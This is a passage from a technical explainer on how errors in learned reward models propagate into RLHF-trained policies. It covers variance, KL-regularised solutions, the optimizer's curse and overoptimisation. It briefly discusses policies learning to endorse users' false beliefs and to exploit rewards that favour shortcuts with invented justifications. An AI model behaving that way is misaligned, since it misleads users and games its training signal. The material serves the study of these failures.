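This is a reduction unless high rewards are so strongly associated with low future value that the second bracket becomes negative. Romoff and colleagues expected the covariance to be zero or positive in most cases. In the robot tasks, where neural networks replaced the simple averages, the measured variance of the target fell by an average of 59.7% with Gaussian noise, 76.7% when random values replaced some rewards, and 62.5% when some rewards were missing.

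Performance also improved when there was enough noise to remove. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, agents that used the fitted reward did 29% better on average than the best alternative, and with a standard deviation of 0.4 they did 176% better. When the robots missed 60% to 80% of their rewards, fitting the reward made little difference on average. With no added noise, the fitted reward made results worse on all four robot tasks, by an average of 8%, and worse in the Atari games by an average of 9%.

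So fitting a reward model adds variance compared with using an exact reward or a fixed rule, but reduces it compared with using single noisy observations. Christiano and colleagues found training less stable with learned rewards than with the simulators' exact rewards. For the two answers above, the estimated gap has a variance of 0.45 when based on one new rating of each, and 0.018 when fitted to 25 ratings of each. Errors in new ratings would average out over a long run while the fitted model's error would not, but people cannot rate every reply in a training run.

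These gains may not carry over directly to human feedback, for two reasons. First, the added noise either left the average reward correct or scaled it down and shifted it by a constant, so averaging recovered the right ordering, whereas averaging human ratings does not remove their bias. Second, these agents kept fitting the reward to new observations as they trained. Developers who use human feedback usually fit the reward model first and leave it unchanged while they train the policy, though collecting new ratings during training is one way to limit the damage from the reward model's errors.

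### Other quantities called variance

At least six quantities are called variance, and a method that reduces one may leave the others unchanged or increase them. For example, the variance of a training target differs from the variance of a reward model over repeated fittings, even though both involve a fitted reward.

| Quantity | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model variance | the ratings, raters and seed used in fitting | the output |
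| Rater disagreement | the person who judges | the output |
| Score spread | the output | the reward model and the policy |
| Gradient noise | the batch of outputs and any fresh noise in their scores | the policy before the update |
| Policy variance | the whole procedure, from ratings to trained policy | the method |
| Output variation | the sample drawn from the policy | the trained policy and the prompt |

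More ratings give a more precise estimate of the share of raters who say yes, but they do not reduce disagreement between raters. For answer A, 70% say yes and 30% say no, so the variance of a single rating stays at 0.21 however many people rate it.

A Bradley–Terry model has no separate place for this disagreement. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, it can express a split vote only through a smaller gap between scores. They use a model that gives each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation across people, and in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

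Φ((mean₁ − mean₂) / √(sd₁² + sd₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in means of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. A difference of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 4 gives 69% as well. In the second case people disagree far more strongly, but a Bradley–Terry model assigns a gap of about 0.81 in both.

Comparisons alone can't determine the richer model's means and standard deviations either, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If 84% of verdicts put an answer above 0 and 31% put it above 1.5, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. They prove that, with these labels, estimates of both converge on the true values as the data grows. More data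 reduces the error in the estimates but not the disagreement they describe. In their experiments on real preference data, the labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated disagreement depends partly on those models.

Score spread is how much a single reward model's scores vary across a policy's outputs. In the jumper question, the reward model is exactly right, but its scores still have a variance of 0.49 under the starting policy. Razin and colleagues call this quantity "reward variance", and a low value can slow training even when the reward model ranks the outputs perfectly.

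The shared name can mislead. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, split the squared error of a reward model over one policy's outputs into

bias² + variance of r̂ + variance of r* − 2 × covariance of r̂ and r*

and describe the variance of r̂ as a measure of instability or sensitivity. For the perfect jumper reward model, the formula gives 0 + 0.49 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.49 = 0. The variance of r̂ is large, but nothing is unstable, because the scores vary exactly as the true reward does. Nobody refits a model to compute this variance, so it cannot show how much the scores would change with new ratings.

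Gradient noise arises because each update uses a limited batch of replies. Even with an exact reward, one batch may happen to contain more replies that mention bleach than another and push the parameters in a slightly different direction. Larger batches and averaging over many updates reduce this noise, but neither changes the error in a fixed reward model. The variance that Romoff and colleagues reduced counts as gradient noise, since noise in the training target makes individual updates noisier.

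Policy variance is closest to what a developer cares about. In the two-answer example, suppose the trained policy always gives the higher-scoring answer. With 25 ratings of each answer, the policy satisfies 70% of people in about 77% of runs and 60% in the rest, so the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. A policy trained on rule 1 has no variance, because it gives the worse answer in every run.

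Wang and colleagues separate two sources of policy variance. If J is the true performance of a trained policy,

variance of J = variance, across reward functions, of the average J + average, across reward functions, of the variance of J

The variance in a trained agent's success comes partly from which reward function the developer happened to get and partly from randomness in training against that function. To estimate each part, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions with five random seeds each. On a task with a key and a locked door, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance in success, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. On robot-control tasks, they estimated that randomness in training and unexplained variation were larger, so a better reward function would have improved results less predictably. A language model wrote these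 reward functions as code, but the same split applies to reward models fitted to ratings.

### The varying outputs of one trained model

A trained policy also has variance, because it can give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They sampled the same models repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. They split the error into bias², which measures the error in a model's average behavior, and variance, which measures how far the model departs from that average. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error.

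Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took longer sequences of actions, in all their settings. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

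Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. BIAS_MESA is the difference between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and BIAS_SPEC is the difference between that objective and what its designers intended. Errors in a reward model belong to BIAS_SPEC. Hägele and colleagues believed this part was negligible in their tasks, which had right answers or unit tests, but worried that it would dominate wherever the training objective is poor. We can therefore learn little from their measurements about policies trained on human ratings.

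BIAS_SPEC also includes the reward model's random error, because a policy learns from only one fitted reward model. In one run, 25 ratings of each answer might happen to favour B, and training might produce a policy that always gives B. Thirty samples from that policy would all be B, so this method would count the entire error as bias, even though a new set of ratings would probably have led to A. Resampling the trained policy cannot detect this variance; detecting it requires fitting a new reward model and training a new policy on it.

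Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to error-incoherence as a measure. On multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that differ from the correct one. When the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the ratio is about 1, however rarely the model is wrong. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125.

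The ratio can rise even as models become more consistent. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions and slips 20% of the time on the other 60. Slips then account for 12 of its 52 errors, a ratio of 0.23. A larger model that always misses 5 questions and slips 10% of the time on the other 95 has a ratio of 9.5/14.5, or 0.66, although it departs from its usual answer less often. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for three model families with four other measures, such as how often two samples disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

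The two findings are compatible. Hägele and colleagues state that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence, because the ratio describes the errors that remain. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become more erratic overall. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called it "incoherence", which invited readers to interpret it that way, and a later version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

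The result on reasoning length has a different weakness. Hard questions take more reasoning and also produce more scattered errors, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, at similar accuracy. The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the correlation would still hold, but it would reflect the questions rather than the models, and would be weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes models erratic.

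Varied outputs are not necessarily errors. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may have several reasonable readings, or a model may have no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between saving people of different nations. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Graham and colleagues also asked leading models 175 questions with clear meanings and either high stakes or clear-cut answers, 20 times each. The models averaged only 1.06 incompatible positions per question.

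## How reward error changes the trained policy

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r̂/λ), which shows how much of a reward model's error reaches the policy. The formula is older than RLHF. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

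With r̂ = r* + b + ε, the exponential splits into a product:

π(y) = π*(y) × exp((b(y) + ε(y))/λ) / M

π* is the ideal policy, which training would reach if the scores were exactly r*, and M makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy is the ideal policy with each output reweighted by exp(error/λ). A score that is 0.5 too high multiplies an output's weight by 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.25.

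### Errors that cancel

Reward error changes the solution only when it differs between replies to the same prompt. An error shared by every reply cancels, like any other constant in the scores, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. For example, a reward model could score every reply to prompts about wool 3 points too high and every reply to prompts about tax 3 points too low without changing the solution.

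A constant added to the scores of only some replies changes the trained policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe how such an offset can arise. Suppose a developer generates helpful answers in one batch and refusals in another, and raters compare replies only within the same batch. Adding any number to the scores of all the refusals leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because the number cancels whenever two refusals are compared. But it changes how often the policy refuses. An offset of 0.5 in favour of refusals multiplies the odds of refusing by 7.4 at λ = 0.25. The same kind of offset can arise between answers with and without written reasoning, or with and without a web search.

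When comparisons connect the replies, the share of raters on each side determines the size of the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. In such cases, Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far in concluding that comparisons record only which reply people prefer, and that reward modelling needs data on how strongly they prefer it. Their example lacks comparisons between answers and refusals, which a developer could fix by having raters compare some of them.

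### The first-order effect on true reward

When the error is small compared with λ, the logarithm of each output's probability changes by approximately

(error − average error) / λ

where the average is over the ideal policy's outputs. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) derives this sensitivity for any distribution whose probabilities are proportional to exponentials of scores. Multiplying each change in probability by the output's true reward and adding up gives the effect on the policy:

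change in true reward ≈ Cov(r*, b)/λ + Cov(r*, ε)/λ

Both covariances are over the outputs of the ideal policy. True reward rises if the errors tend to favour good outputs and falls if they tend to favour bad ones. Errors unrelated to quality have no first-order effect, however large their variance. *Action Shaping* (2026) finds the same covariance in multi-step tasks, where the long-run value of an action replaces r*.

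The bias b is the same in every fitting, so the term Cov(r*, b)/λ shifts every run by the same amount. The random error ε averages to zero for each output, so Cov(r*, ε)/λ also averages to zero across fittings, though it can be large in any one of them. To first order, random error therefore changes individual runs but not their average.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a starting policy gives a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its expected true reward is 0.5. The reward model scores the fair and good answers correctly but may get the poor one wrong. The exact solution then earns the following true reward:

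| Score of the poor answer | True reward, λ = 0.5 | True reward, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.682 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 too low | 0.835 | 0.938 |
| 1.5 too high | 0.290 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 too low | 0.861 | 0.940 |

When λ = 0.5, the ideal policy gives the poor answer 9.0% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.5 too high, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.090 × (0 − 0.788) = −0.035, and dividing by λ predicts that mean satisfaction will fall by 0.071. If the score is 0.5 too low, the formula predicts a rise of 0.071. The actual changes are −0.106 and +0.048. The formula gets the direction right but the size only roughly, because it is accurate only when the error is small relative to λ, and here they are equal.

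If a fitting is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, the reward model has no bias, but the average true reward still drops from 0.788 to 0.759, a second-order effect. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in a training method that weights groups of sampled answers by the exponentials of their rewards. In that method, zero-mean noise has no first-order effect on the average update, and the remaining effect is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of a temperature, which corresponds to λ.

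When errors are smaller, the true reward varies much more between runs than its average changes. Suppose all three scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the true reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.035 across fittings, while its average falls by only about 0.003. In other problems, random error can raise the average slightly. This can happen when the policy's most probable output is bad and each good output is rare, because random error tends to move probability away from the most probable output.

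### Why a weaker penalty can narrow the spread

A weaker penalty can reduce the effect of a reward error, even though the first-order formula divides by λ. For the errors of 0.5, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 shrank the gap between the lucky and unlucky fittings from 0.15 to 0.10.

The covariance also depends on λ, because it is taken over the outputs of the ideal policy, which changes as the penalty weakens. With correct scores, the poor answer's probability falls from 9.0% to 1.6%, and an error in the score of an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect. The predicted change in true reward therefore shrinks from 0.071 to 0.029, even though halving λ doubles the effect of a given covariance. The good answer still has the highest score at both settings, so weakening the penalty further would bring all three policies closer to always giving it.

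An error of 1.5 raises the poor answer's score to 1.5, above the good answer's 1. Weakening the penalty now concentrates the policy on the poor answer, and true reward falls from 0.290 to 0.125, both below the untrained policy's 0.5. When the score is 1.5 too low, the policy does about as well as before, so the gap between the two fittings widens from 0.57 to 0.82.

The boundary is an error of exactly 1, which gives the poor and good answers the same score. Training then makes them equally likely, and the true reward stays at 0.5 whatever the value of λ. Under a heavy penalty, a general version of this boundary applies. The gain from training is approximately

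[Var(r*) + Cov(r*, error)]/λ

over the starting policy's outputs, so training helps unless the errors run against r* strongly enough to outweigh its own variance. In the example, Var(r*) is 0.167 and an error of 1 makes the covariance −0.167. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, study generative models steered by a combination of several cheap rewards and reach a similar conclusion. Such a combination can raise the true reward under a sufficiently heavy penalty even when the cheap rewards lack some of the information that determines r*.

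The policy is most sensitive to ranking when two answers have nearly the same score. Suppose two equally likely answers are tied, and refitting the reward model raises one score by 0.02. At λ = 0.5 the policy gives that answer 51% of the time. At λ = 0.005 it does so 98% of the time, and with no penalty it always does. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that without regularisation, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the best policy jump like this, although the highest achievable reward changes only slightly. Adding a bonus for randomness in the outputs, which is a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, removes the jump but makes the policy less decisive.

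A jump between two answers does little harm if they are truly about equally good, but it matters when the score leaves out something that r* includes. Xu's example is a reward that checks only the final answer to a problem, and so gives sound reasoning the same score as a shortcut with an invented justification. A tiny error can then determine which of them the policy produces.

### The loss on the penalised objective

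An underrated poor answer raised the true reward above what correct scores achieved. This looks like a free gain from error, but the policy also moved further from its starting point. To count both effects, we can score each policy by the objective that the developer would have used if r* were available:

J(π) = expected r* − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The loss from reward error on this objective has an exact form. Taking logarithms of the solution for the ideal policy gives r* = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z, where Z is its normalising constant. Substituting this into J leaves

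J(π) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is zero when π is the ideal policy, so

J(π*) − J(π) = λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

This identity holds for any policy, including one that does not maximise its own reward model's score. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use it in *How to post-train on a surrogate* to analyse training against an imperfect automated judge. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends it to multi-step tasks by adding up the divergence at each step.

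Here are the figures for the three answers at λ = 0.5, with small discrepancies from rounding:

| Score of the poor answer | True reward | KL from start | Objective J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.654 | 0 |
| 0.5 too high | 0.682 | 0.123 | 0.620 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 too low | 0.835 | 0.385 | 0.643 | 0.012 |

Errors in both directions lower J. Underrating the poor answer raised the true reward by 0.048, but the extra divergence raised the penalty by 0.059. A developer willing to accept a KL divergence of 0.385 could have had a true reward of 0.840 with correct scores and λ of about 0.39. J doesn't measure satisfaction, because the penalty is only a safeguard and the person asking the question doesn't benefit from a low KL divergence as such. J correctly measures how much an error matters only if λ reflects how much the developer wants to limit the policy's movement.

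To relate the loss to the error itself, Dandapanthula and colleagues follow a path of rewards that runs from r̂ to r*. At a fraction t of the way along, the reward is r̂ + t(r* − r̂), and Var_t is the variance of the error over the outputs of the policy that is optimal for that reward. The loss is exactly

(1/λ) × ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(error) dt

For a small error, the variance hardly changes along the path, and the integral of (1 − t) is one half, so the loss is about Var(error)/(2λ). Sargood and colleagues derive a matching approximation for a heavy penalty, with a KL divergence of about Var(error)/(2λ²). Under a heavy penalty, the starting, trained and ideal policies are nearly the same, so the variance is similar whichever one supplies the outputs.

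This variance is over outputs within one fitting, like the score spread, and a constant error contributes nothing to it. Averaging it over fittings brings in reward-model variance. Since b is fixed and ε averages zero for every output, the cross term between them disappears:

average loss ≈ [Var(b) + E Var(ε)] / (2λ)

To this order, a bias and a random error that vary equally over the outputs therefore cause the same average loss. In the example, the formula gives a loss of 0.020 for an error of 0.5 in either direction. The exact loss is 0.034 when the reward model is too high and 0.012 when it is too low. A reward model that is too high half the time and too low half the time therefore causes an average loss of 0.023, while one that is always too high causes a loss of 0.034 in every run.

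Random error lowers J even though it has no first-order effect on average true reward. The ideal policy maximizes J, so a small step away from it in any direction lowers J only in proportion to the square of the step. When an error happens to raise the true reward, the KL penalty rises by the same amount to first order.

The square also affects how many ratings a developer needs, because four times as many would cut the random part of the loss to about a quarter. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind. With the KL penalty, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(target loss) once the target is small enough, whereas in earlier analyses it grew with the square of that ratio. Halving the loss then takes about twice as much data instead of four times. A weaker penalty increases the data needed. The result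 assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters gives exactly the true reward, so it does not cover the part of the loss caused by lasting bias. It also assumes an exact optimiser and a starting policy whose outputs reveal the errors that matter.

### Errors too large for the approximation

The estimate Var(error)/(2λ) can be badly wrong when an error is several times larger than λ. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case in which the judge overrates a bad output that the starting policy rarely gives. Suppose a good answer has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, while a bad one has a true reward of −1 and a score of +1. If the starting policy gives the bad answer 1% of the time, the mean squared error over its outputs is only 0.04.

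At λ = 0.2, training on these scores raises the bad answer's share from 1% to 60%. The exact loss on the objective is 1.02. The approximation gives 0.10 using the starting policy's outputs, and less than 0.001 using those of the ideal policy, which almost never gives the bad answer. Both estimates are far too low because training moves the policy towards outputs that were rare among those people rated.

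The same problem is worse when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme overestimates are far more common than under a bell curve. A few outputs can then dominate the average of exp(error/λ). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors.

### The covariance identity

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid small-error approximations by working with the exact solution throughout. Let w = exp(r̂/λ)/Z be the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. For any quantity g that one might measure, their identity is

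average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, w)

with the covariance over the starting policy's outputs. It follows in one line. The average of g after training is the starting policy's average of g × w, and w itself averages 1, so subtracting the original average of g leaves a covariance. For the three answers with correct scores and λ = 0.5, the factors are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. The average of r* × w is 0.788, and subtracting 0.5 gives a gain of 0.288.

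The quantity g can differ from the reward used in training. Setting g = r* while computing w from r̂ gives the true gain from training on an imperfect reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove the same identity and set g to 1 for replies that endorse a user's false belief and 0 for all others. They warn against extrapolating from light training, because as the penalty weakens, a few endorsing replies with very high scores can dominate the weights. Endorsement can then start to rise even though endorsing replies score lower on average.

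The identity also lets a developer forecast the gain without any training, by sampling replies from the starting policy, scoring them and computing the covariance. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on safety and summarisation, about a thousand replies per prompt were usually enough. More were needed when λ was small, because the estimate then depends on a few high-scoring replies. To forecast the true gain, however, the developer would need r* for the same replies, or a reference reward in its place.

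### What the Apple results say about an imperfect reward

Proposition 3 in the paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who work at Apple, applies the identity once with r* as the training reward and once with r̂, then subtracts. The result simplifies to a covariance over the ideal policy's outputs:

true reward of π* − true reward of π = −Cov(r*, exp(error/λ)/M)

The proposition is exact for errors of any size. For small errors, the exponential is approximately 1 + error/λ, which gives the first-order formula.

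As λ falls, the factor exp(error/λ) grows exponentially for an overrated output, but the covariance need not. When the poor answer's score was 0.5 too high, halving λ reduced the gap in true reward from 0.106 to 0.085. When it was 0.5 too low, the gap was negative at both settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the proposition to mean that the damage from reward error grows exponentially as λ falls, and that this explains why aggressive training on a learned reward goes wrong. The proposition allows severe damage from a weak penalty, as with the error of 1.5, but whether it happens depends on which outputs the reward model overrates.

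Proposition 4 gives an upper limit on the gap, in either direction:

|gap in true reward| ≤ (W/λ) × SD(r*) × RMS(error)

SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward and RMS(error) is the root mean square of the error, both over the starting policy's outputs. W is the largest factor by which training on r̂, on r* or on any blend of the two could multiply an output's probability. If both rewards lie between −B and B, then W is at most exp(2B/λ), so for any fixed λ the gap shrinks to zero as the error does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this result to prove that averaging many independent, unbiased reward models brings the policy's true reward to the ideal.

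The limit is very loose as a numerical guarantee. In the three-answer example, each answer starts with a probability of one third, so no factor can exceed 3. With W = 3 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.71, while the actual gap is 0.106. At λ = 0.25 the limit is 1.41, more than the full range of the true reward. A language model's replies can have tiny starting probabilities, so W could be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, exp(2B/λ) is about 485 million. The limit also counts constant error, which has no effect, although the proof includes a tighter version that uses the variance of the error.

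The paper assumes that reward models are unbiased and leaves systematic bias to future work. The averaging theorem needs that assumption, but the algebra behind Propositions 3 and 4 doesn't use it, so both apply to any single fitted reward model, whatever mixture of b and ε its error contains.

### When training stops short of the optimum

More seriously, both propositions assume that training reaches the exact solution, which PPO and GRPO do not. In the safety experiment, the best PPO and GRPO runs raised the reward model's score by 2.08 and 2.12, out of a possible 2.76 over the range of KL divergence tested. The identity J(π*) − J(π) = λ × KL(π ‖ π*) still holds for such policies, but their distance from the ideal comes from both reward error and incomplete optimisation.

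Incomplete optimisation can also change which errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training as it proceeds, without a KL penalty. In their simplest case, each output has its own parameter, which changes at the rate

π(y) × (score of y − current average score)

so an output has to be both probable and better than average to gain much. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer (r* = 0.5) 80% of the time, a bad one (0) 19% of the time and an excellent one (1) only 1% of the time. With correct scores the average is 0.41. The mediocre answer's parameter rises at 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.006, so training at first strengthens the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, its parameter starts to fall and the excellent answer's rises fastest.

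Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to a mediocre output can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and that an error like this one can therefore make true reward rise faster than correct scores would. Error can never improve J in the exact solution, because training already reaches the optimum there. Their proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies, but they also report experiments with language models.

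The two kinds of analysis differ most on rare outputs. In the exact solution, an overrated answer that starts with 1% of the probability can end up with most of it. Shang and colleagues, however, prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect over a fixed period of policy-gradient training. The results are compatible because the starting probability below which errors are negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A short run may never find an overrated output that a longer run, or a best-of-n search over thousands of replies, would select.

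## How selecting for high scores turns random error into loss

Suppose a policy writes ten equally good answers to a question, and a reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true reward by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the error. Best-of-n selection and policy training both favour high scores, so they also favour answers that the reward model overrates by chance.

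### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and whoever acts on it should expect a disappointment of that size. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because an option that is clearly the best can get the highest estimate without a lucky error. A 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated figures but didn't change this pattern.

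The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. It averages 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good answers, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can leave the person who asked with a worse one when the answers differ in quality, because random error can raise a worse answer's score above a better one's. If all the answers are equally good, the person loses nothing, and only the score is misleading.

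Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that improve their own instructions. A language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tested each on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the task and model. A Gaussian formula like the one below predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated it where a few rewrites performed very badly.

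### Independent errors waste effort

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's possible answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The reward model adds errors with mean 0 and variance σ² that are independent of the true rewards. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by

exp(r̂/λ) = exp(r*/λ) × exp(ε/λ)

Multiplying a normal distribution with variance v by exp(x/λ) moves its mean up by v/λ and leaves its variance unchanged. Training therefore raises the average true reward by s²/λ and the average error by σ²/λ. Moving a normal distribution by a distance m costs a KL divergence of m²/(2v), so the two moves together cost

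K = (s² + σ²)/(2λ²)

At a fixed λ, the noise does not reduce the true gain at all. It makes the policy move further from its starting point, partly in pursuit of errors. To compare policies that have moved equally far, solve for λ at a given K and substitute:

true gain = s × √(2K) × ρ, where ρ = s/√(s² + σ²)

gain in score = true gain / ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true reward. When the errors vary as much as the true rewards do (s = σ), ρ is 0.71. The true gain is then 29% lower than with correct scores, and the score rises by twice the true gain. With s = σ = 1 and K = 2, for example, correct scores would give a true gain of 2. Noisy scores give a true gain of 1.41, while the score rises by 2.83. Reaching a true gain of 2 with the noisy scores would take twice the KL divergence.

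Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no training method can raise a policy's average reward by more than s√(2K) if the starting policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here s is the standard deviation of those rewards and K is the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for ten answers. That limits the gain to 1.67 standard deviations, and picking the best of ten achieves 1.54. If the true reward and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer's score averages 2.18 and its true reward averages 1.09.

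If a reward model's errors are independent across a very large number of answers, refitting it would change which answers it overrates but hardly change the total loss, because each fit overrates about the same share of answers. Variance in the reward model therefore causes about the same loss in every run, as a bias would. Real reward models tend to make similar errors on similar answers, so the loss also varies somewhat between runs.

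Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which in this model means multiplying each score's distance from the average by ρ². This removes the overestimate, but when every score is equally noisy, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same answer still scores highest.

Independent noise of this kind wastes effort, but it does not make the policy worse than its starting point. This holds even when the errors are not normally distributed, as long as they are independent of quality and the average of exp(ε/λ) is finite. The errors then increase the weight of good and bad answers by the same average factor, so the true reward at each λ is the same as it would be with correct scores, and it keeps rising as λ falls.

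Selecting on noisy scores can do harm when the option passed over is better than average. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the current instructions, so a worse rewrite with a lucky score could replace good instructions. In their model, if every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses new test questions, performance declines steadily even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. They saw such a decline in exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones.

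### When true reward falls

A trained policy gets worse only if the reward model's errors depend in some way on the quality of the answers. Bias can create that dependence, and so can random error if the scores of poor answers are noisier than those of good ones.

Suppose half of a policy's possible answers are good (r* = 1) and of a familiar kind, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other half are useless (r* = 0) and come in many unfamiliar styles. Their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are therefore unbiased and uncorrelated with quality.

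Training multiplies the weight of the good answers by exp(1/λ). The weight of the useless ones grows on average by exp(1/(2λ²)), because the exponential gains more from an overestimate than it loses from an equal underestimate. This gives the following results:

| | True reward, correct scores | True reward, noisy scores | Average noisy score | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
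| λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 2.64 | 3.90 |

(The KL divergences are for the noisy scores.)

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises, peaks and then falls well below where it began. This is overoptimisation, and it happens even though the errors in the score are unbiased. Under a strong penalty, the policy responds mostly to the difference in average score between good answers (1) and useless ones (0). As the penalty weakens, it concentrates on the few useless answers whose scores are two or three standard deviations too high. Errors that large appear only if there are many useless answers, but a language model can produce enough of them.

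*Catastrophic Goodhart* uses a similar example to show that unbiased errors are not enough for good results. Very good and very bad outputs receive exact scores, while the scores of mediocre outputs, whose true rewards are between −1 and 1, have an error variance of 4. As selection becomes stricter, nearly all the top scorers are mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The paper says their average true reward approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because the best mediocre outputs need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but this is still far below what correct scores would achieve.

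### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also undo the gains from training if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. The average of exp(ε/λ) is then infinite, so the argument that independent noise is harmless at a fixed λ fails.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when a starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof raises the total probability of all outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew.

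Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and c = 1. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of these outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand, at a KL divergence of 0.013. With t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is only 0.00003. Under a normal distribution, raising the probability to 1/t would require a KL divergence of about t/2, which increases with the threshold.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved from its starting point earns almost the same true reward as before, however high its score. A KL penalty does not prevent this because the penalty for such a small change is close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers selecting outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and some further conditions hold, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the average for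 unselected outputs as the threshold rises.

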